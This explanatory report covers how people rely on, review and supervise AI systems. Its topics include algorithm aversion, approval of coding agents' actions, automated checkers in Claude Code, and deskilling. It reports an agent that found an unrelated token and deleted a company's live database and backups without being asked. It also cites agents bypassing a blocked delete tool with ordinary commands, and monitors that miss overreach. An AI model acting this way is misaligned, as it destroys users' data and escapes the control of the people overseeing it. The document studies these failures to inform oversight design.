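Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated system's advice in favour of one's own or another person's judgement, even when the system is more reliable. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people become more averse after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, even when it still outperforms humans. Algorithm aversion can be as dangerous as automation bias. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

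The best evidence of under-reliance among professionals comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five senior specialists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

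The radiologists moved their answers towards the AI's predictions, but not far enough, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. This alone would still have left them better off than without the AI, because they would have been giving good advice some weight rather than none.

The harm came from a second mistake, treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks there is a 70% chance of pneumonia, and the AI also reports 70%. If the starting chance was 50% and the two opinions were independent, together they would justify an estimate of 84%. But if both opinions are based on the same shadow, the AI's adds almost nothing and the estimate should stay near 70%. The radiologists did better with AI when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to the radiologist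 alone or to the AI alone, unless people can learn to combine the two sources properly.

Danish family doctors made similar mistakes. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 of them written cases of possible urinary infection, followed by a test result. Some doctors learned that the result came from an AI, and others that it came from a dipstick, the chemical strip they use every day. The two were equally accurate, but doctors changed their minds 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Those who used it gave too much weight to information that repeated what they already knew. Despite the doctors' scepticism about AI, its results led to more antibiotic prescriptions in this experiment.

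### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues looked for over-reliance and under-reliance in the same task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had been to university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

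In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to determine the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials where it gave advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

Cadets knew more about AI and were less likely to think it more accurate than people. They were nearly twice as likely to switch their answer when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains this. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason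 to stand by their first answer. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they cannot rule out the effects of every other difference between future officers surveyed in 2025 and civilians surveyed in 2022.

Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The 516 trials counted for the cadets are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

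### When people over-rely and when they under-rely

Part of the difference between these experiments may come from who answers first. Beck's participants and the Greek teachers started with an answer already on the screen, and their usual mistake was to leave it unchanged. The Danish doctors and the cadets formed their own view before they saw the advice, and they were slow to give it up. In both cases, people changed the starting answer too little. A case officer who opens a file with "42: not eligible" at the top starts with an answer already given, as the teachers did.

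People also over-rely on AI when they cannot do the task themselves. A reviewer who does not understand the rule for counting emissions cannot tell that the AI has broken it, however sceptical she is. Competing work and time pressure also increase over-reliance, as the studies with the flight simulator and the pathologists' countdown showed. Under-reliance is more likely when people have a familiar alternative, such as the dipstick, or are confident in their own skill.

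It is less certain whether expertise protects people. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real jobs. Results from online workers may therefore be a poor guide to how experts, such as radiologists, use AI at work.

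But professionals can miss AI mistakes too. Digital Health Insights describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI classified patients by their sensitivity to a treatment, and doctors judged how well the treatment worked on them. In one experiment, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice that it had no effect. They were also no better at spotting the AI's classification errors than lay people in an earlier study.

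Most of these experiments probably make checking look easier than it is in an office. Four of the last seven figures in Beck's experiment were wrong, and every teacher saw a wrong grade. Participants worked for minutes, often on a single task. An officer may be checking files at the end of a long week, and if only one in 200 contains an error, she has much less reason to expect one. Unlike the participants, though, she might learn over months where the system tends to fail, if somebody tells her about the errors she missed.

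### Fewer errors and fewer corrections

Decisions can improve even when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, they correct *e* × *c* of all cases and leave *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong. Suppose an agency replaces a system that is wrong in 5% of cases with one that is wrong in 0.5%, and its reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 20%. The last column shows what happens if a faulty update then raises the new system's error rate to 5% and the reviewers have not yet adjusted.

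| Per 10,000 claims | Old system | New system | New system after a faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Corrected by reviewers | 400 | 10 | 100 |
| Still wrong after review | 100 | 40 | 400 |

With the new system, errors reach claimants in 0.4% of cases, down from 1%, so the agency can fairly say its decisions have improved. But people now correct 0.1% of cases, down from 4%. An officer who handles 40 claims a day used to correct one or two a day, and now corrects one every 25 working days.

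The review may even add more errors than it removes. If officers also overturn 0.2% of the new system's correct decisions, they add about 20 errors while removing 10, so the agency would make fewer mistakes without them. A manager who looks only at accuracy would have good reason to cut the time for review, which would lower the catch rate further.

After the faulty update, 400 in 10,000 claimants receive a wrong decision signed by an officer. If the officers still caught 80% of errors, the number would be 100.

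## What happens when people must approve an AI agent's actions?

Unlike a case officer reviewing a score, an engineer supervising an AI agent judges actions, such as deleting a file or changing a live database. Each action happens as soon as she approves it. Most evidence on how well people do this comes from programming, where companies adopted agents first. In a February 2026 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

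### How an agent reaches live data

A language model only produces text, so it needs a second program, called a harness, to act for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The user sets a task, and the model writes a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness carries out the request and sends back the result, and the model writes its next request. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session. The commands run with the user's privileges, so an agent on an engineer's computer can usually open whatever the engineer can.

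A company's live database is often on another firm's servers, and an agent needs a credential to reach it. One common kind is an API token, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password. The server checks whether the token is valid and what it permits, but it can't tell whether the request came from an engineer, a scheduled script or an agent. An engineer who saves a token in a file may therefore be giving it to every agent that can read her files.

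The permission prompt comes between the model's request and the harness's action. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*. Harnesses also apply fixed rules, but an agent can easily get around them by accident. Zhong and colleagues found cases in which a harness blocked its own delete tool and the agent then deleted the file with an ordinary command.

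### Why approving an action is harder than reviewing advice

An engineer who doubts an AI agent's command has to predict what it will do, whereas an officer who doubts a score of 42 can compare it with the claimant's file without changing anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most products in use show the raw command on a single line. Technical users can often judge such a line, but other people usually cannot.

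Even a technical user sees only the next step when asked to approve an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

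Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43%, and those who also saw the original instruction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third plus a sentence stating the consequence, and approved 24%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but missing information clearly explains many of the unsafe approvals. The extra information took time to read, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the stated consequence.

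Reviewing requests takes a lot of time when an agent makes dozens of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee said that careful approval defeated the point of using an agent because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well understate this. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. It is similar to the complacency that earlier experiments found in people monitoring reliable machines, but each check also interrupts other work.

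### Anthropic's figures

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

Approving 97% of prompts could be sensible if nearly all the commands are safe. Anthropic paid for a study of what people do with a dangerous one, in which 1,053 professional testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about what they approved.

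The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The totals Anthropic gives are enough to work out how often the testers and the check agreed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the check failed. People who want a human and a machine to review everything, as most Americans did for medical scans, may be assuming that the human will catch mistakes the machine misses.

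About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Some of those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. The automated check blocked about the same share throughout.

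Anthropic introduced automated checking, which it calls auto mode, as a preview on 24 March, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The configuration for health data covered by the US privacy law HIPAA still starts in manual mode, though.

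### How far to trust the tester study

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping to ask for approval. It commissioned the study and published the results in the article announcing the new default. The testers also worked on invented projects, with no data of their own to lose. An engineer whose database holds customers' accounts would probably read a deletion command more carefully, but the study didn't measure how much more.

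People caught far more in independent experiments. With the plainest prompt, Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 60% of these.

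However, half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were unsafe, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's were overreach. Such frequent errors probably make checking look easier than it is, as in the experiments on checking AI's answers. Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and some of the overreach was mild enough that people may have wanted it. For example, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

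Yan's results also suggest that fatigue isn't the whole explanation. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, including all seven cases of overreach. They had far fewer prompts, yet they approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the group that reviewed everything. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. All three groups reported feeling in control.

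Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

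Automated checks can also look better than they are if they block too much. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported tests in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic called the check arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews each action by hand. In August it still advised users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service.

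These weaknesses probably don't reverse the result for routine coding, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide. They matter more for an engineer who makes two changes a week to a hospital's patient database and reads each command twice, and nobody has compared reviewers like her with the automated check.

### What experienced users do

Experienced users let Claude Code run without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's February study, new users turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. In Anthropic's interpretation, beginners seldom need to interrupt the agent because they check each step beforehand, while experienced users let it work and step in when something looks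 wrong.

The figures fit that reading, but they don't show that the experienced users' method catches more errors. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic warned that some users may simply have been adjusting the product to their taste, because at that time it required approval of every action by default. People also interrupted the agent for different reasons. In 32% of cases they wanted to add missing technical context or correct the agent, but in 17% it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

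Outside data confirm that people who let an agent run still check and correct its work. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they asked for corrections after the agent had finished responding to about 46% of their prompts. In Salerno's survey, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 52% said they checked the result at the end.

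Both habits depend on noticing that something is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made a test fail, but when the code passed the tests, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. A correction also comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of something.

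### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for bookings, payments and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on the servers of Railway, a cloud provider.

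The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Instead of reporting this, it set out to delete a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database and its backups, and according to Crane both were gone in nine seconds.

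When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its instructions on destructive commands. This text, which newspapers and Crane called a confession, is weak evidence about the cause because a language model will write a plausible explanation for almost anything when asked. The sequence of events is better established. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume without being told to delete a database.

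The agent's deletion would have been a serious error even if the volume had held only test data, because nobody had asked for it and PocketOS had created the token for another purpose. Such errors are fairly common. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted how often they did more than the user had authorised. Claude Code did so in none of the scenarios when the prompt included a statement of what was allowed, and in 17.1% of them without it.

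This error threatened live data because the **credential** was too broad. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, including permission to delete volumes. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that Railway's process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. A script or an engineer using the same token could also have deleted the volume by mistake.

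The deletion became a crisis because it also erased the **backups**. Railway stored a customer's regular backups in the same volume as the data, and its documentation stated that wiping the volume deleted them too. Its website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. The newest other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On the Saturday, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that PocketOS worked from the old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that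 deleted company's entire database* (2026) also reported that the data appeared to be fully recovered. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but Abdelwahab did not say whether it used them here.

PocketOS therefore lost its data for only a few days, but only Railway could restore it, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether that was possible. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee at first told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that a deletion sent by a program was immediate and permanent. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to such deletions.

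Crane doesn't mention anyone approving the deletion. If an approval prompt had appeared, it would probably have shown the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and digits identifying the volume, with nothing about customers, live data or backups. An engineer who read it carefully would still have had reason to refuse, because she had asked for work on staging, not a deletion. But if she had already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon, she might have approved it without reading it carefully.

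Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the cases where they could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so the share of permanent losses among all such errors is probably lower.

### Has control moved to the checker?

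In auto mode, a second model reviews actions "instead of you", according to Anthropic's documentation. One reading of the new default is that people have given one machine the right to approve another's actions. The same company makes both models, and most users will never see the actions that the check allows. Users can still switch back to manual mode or add their own prohibitions, but these options help only people who know when to use them. The program also returns to asking users if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

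The automated check also has to infer what the user meant by a request, which the user already knows. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A command that the user did request can also do more than she expects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a database update that passed the automated check and also deleted three tables.

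*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* supports this reading by arguing more broadly that people must supervise agents while they work. Developers can't list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and people who review only the finished work miss errors. Automatic approval removes the only point at which people had to check the agent's actions.

On the other reading, people had already lost most of that control, and the new default lets them focus their attention where it is more useful. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the policy states. Testers who let through 86% of dangerous commands had formal authority over the agent but very little effective authority. A quarter of Claude Code sessions already started with no checks, and in those the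 automated check adds protection without taking any decision away from a person.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. They reject plans 13 times as often, and each plan governs many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using an AI model to classify the decisions in each. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, and each of their prompts led to about ten actions. This division of work existed before auto mode became the default.

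But a person may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous steps. No one has yet planted such steps in plans and counted how many people notice. It is also unclear whether users spend the time they save on better supervision. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which could leave less time to review each one.

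The second reading seems more convincing for everyday programming, where most mistakes are easy to reverse, so people lose little by giving up approvals they barely read. The first is more convincing for critical data. A plan for the PocketOS task would have described a routine job in staging. An engineer could have thought carefully and still approved it, because the deletion only came up after the agent met an obstacle. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand has the same problem, because the user has to know beforehand which tasks will reach live data.

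## Does relying on AI weaken the skills needed to take over again?

People can take back control from an AI system only if someone can do the work without it. An engineer who stops an AI agent halfway through a database change has to finish or reverse the change herself. An agency that switches off a faulty scoring system still has to decide that day's claims.

An officer who assessed back injuries for ten years and then spent five approving an AI system's scores may have become slow and unsure at assessing them himself. This is deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine takes it over. A colleague who joined last year never learned to assess a back injury, so he has no skill to refresh. The agency can also lose its institutional capacity, meaning the staff, manual procedures and contracts it needs to run without the system. Skilled officers can do little if the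 agency has cut two-thirds of their colleagues, or if only the vendor can export the claims history.

A few weeks of practice may restore a faded skill, but training someone from scratch can take years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that data on AI use come mostly from people who already have their skills, so the data reveal little about whether newcomers are acquiring skills. The paper also cites economists who worry that automating entry-level tasks removes the work that juniors learn from.

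### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared this rate at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI.

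In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before and after the system was introduced, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

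| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even with AI on, doctors found adenomas slightly less often than before they had it, though after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. If we compared detection with and without AI only in the second period, AI would appear to raise it by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had also become used to it.

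However, the study was observational, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at about the same time, on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors were hurrying. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after a few unusually high months. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed.

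It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other influences would have had little effect on such experienced doctors' skills within a few months. But by the same reasoning, doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may simply have searched less carefully when the AI was off. Patients' adenomas would be missed in either case, but attention can probably be restored faster than skill.

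### Later colonoscopy studies

In their reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

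The Norwegian researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3%, but after adjustment the final rate was no different from the rate before AI. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither lost nor gained skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish one, but not one of about 5 percentage points.

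Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A fall in performance might therefore last only as long as people expect the machine to help. If so, officers would recover after their agency switched off its system for good, but occasional outages would come when their performance was at its lowest.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, fits this explanation less well. One hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and its doctors worked in both kinds of room. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, but they may have improved with practice, which could hide some loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the same researchers wrote that the studies of deskilling differ too much in period, population and method to settle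 the question.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes, though most have tested learners rather than experts. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers fraction problems, provided some of the volunteers with an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, while people who had worked alone solved 77%. Among the AI users, those who reported asking mainly for answers solved 65%, and those who reported asking for hints solved 76%. The session took about 15 minutes and correct answers earned no extra pay, so some people may have lost interest rather than ability.

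Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) had 52 software developers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and gave half of the developers AI help. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to supervise AI. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some members spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

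In other experiments, people given AI later did better without it than people who had never had it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught medical trainees to recognise lung cancer on scans. Those who trained on scans marked by AI later classified 71.0% of new scans correctly without help, compared with 67.8% for those who trained without AI. In a second experiment, trainees who used AI for 15 scans did better on the next 15, without AI, than trainees who had never had it.

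The results seem to depend on whether the person still does the thinking. The lung system outlined the suspicious spot and listed its features, which showed trainees where to look, whereas Liu's assistant would give a finished answer to anyone who typed "answer?". Among Contractor and Reyes's students, those who had AI write for them produced better essays at first but had no advantage a week later. But in most of these experiments people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

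A school trial that Fan describes avoids this problem by assigning the type of help at random. Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 secondary school students and gave some of them an ordinary GPT-4 tutor for maths practice. These students' practice scores rose by 48%, but they scored 17% lower than students without AI on a later unaided exam. Another group had a version that gave hints rather than solutions, and the researchers detected no loss on the exam.

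These experiments are reasonable evidence that AI can stop newcomers from learning a skill, but they provide little evidence about whether experts lose one over years. Contractor and Reyes mention one study that included experts, by Autor and colleagues. In that study, using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

### What airline pilots have to practise

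Aviation has the longest record of people handing skilled work to machines and sometimes having to take it back within seconds. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so at least part of the skill they lacked was one they had never learned.

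Pilots lose some skills more than others when automation does most of the flying. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit". The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft mostly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Assessing a benefits claim is almost entirely this second kind of work, so a case officer may be more vulnerable than a pilot.

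US rules require airline pilots to practise manual flying in a simulator, including flying slowly, flying without reliable airspeed readings, flying departures and arrivals on instruments, and recovering from stalls. Pilots must also have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. The required practice doesn't depend on whether pilots feel rusty, which would be a poor guide for anyone who seldom works without automation.

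### Do lost skills matter if the machine is always available?

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool detects something reliably, doctors may practise detection less and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

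The objection is sound when failures are rare, a delay does little harm and an independent backup exists. Suppose an agency has two scoring systems, each down for one hour in 100. If they fail independently, both will be down at the same time for one hour in 10,000, and keeping a large staff ready for that hour would be wasteful. But if half of each system's downtime comes from a shared cloud provider, both will be down together for at least one hour in 200, 50 times as often. PocketOS's backups had the same weakness, since they shared a volume with the live data.

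A single failure can also affect many organisations at once. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries had to postpone treatment or go back to paper. A hospital in that position can't easily borrow staff or systems from neighbouring hospitals with the same problem.

A backup doesn't help when the dispute is about the decision itself. Denise Harker's benefits appeal needs someone who can read the physiotherapist's report and judge how severe her injury is. If nobody on the panel can do that, they can only run the scoring system again, even if the system is working perfectly.

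Correlated errors are harder to notice than an outage because every system appears to be working. Two AI models that learned from similar records may misread the same letter in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. People who learned from an AI can share mistakes too. He and colleagues calculated the accuracy of three-trainee panels deciding by majority vote. Panels trained without AI were 5.1 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent. For trainees who had trained with AI and then worked alone, the shortfall was 6.4 points. The AI-trained panels were still more accurate overall, but an agency that wants people to catch its system's mistakes should probably train some of them without it.

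### How to test whether people could take over

An organisation can't tell from the work people do with AI whether they could take over without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths problems that AI could easily solve with problems it could not. After ChatGPT's release, students' retention of the first kind fell in supervised tests but appeared to rise in unsupervised ones, probably because they were using AI during the test. An organisation that runs a takeover drill therefore has to make sure that people can't use AI during it.

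Harker's agency could run a timed drill every three months. Officers would decide a sample of old claims from the original documents, with no scores or summaries, and experienced assessors would check the results. The agency would record how long each claim took, how many decisions were wrong and how many officers could finish. It should report newcomers' results separately, since an average could hide that only staff nearing retirement can still do the work.

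The agency could use the time per claim to estimate how long it could cope without the system. Suppose 25 officers each decide 40 claims a day with the system, just enough for the 1,000 that arrive. If each can decide only eight without it, the backlog grows by 800 a day and reaches 4,000 after a five-day outage. If the agency can then process 100 extra claims a day, it will need 40 working days to catch up, and some claimants will miss rent payments meanwhile. Even perfectly skilled officers would not prevent the backlog, because there are too few of them.

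A drill shows how well officers decide without AI now, but not whether using AI has made them worse. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" as the quality of people's unaided decisions after repeated AI help, minus what that quality would have been had they never received any. A negative value suggests deskilling. The agency can't observe the same officers with and without that history, but it could introduce the system in randomly chosen offices first. If officers there got 82% of drill claims right after a year, and officers in the waiting offices got 88%, the estimated effect would be −6 percentage points. Comparing results only with last year's could miss some of the decline if a new training course had improved everyone's work.

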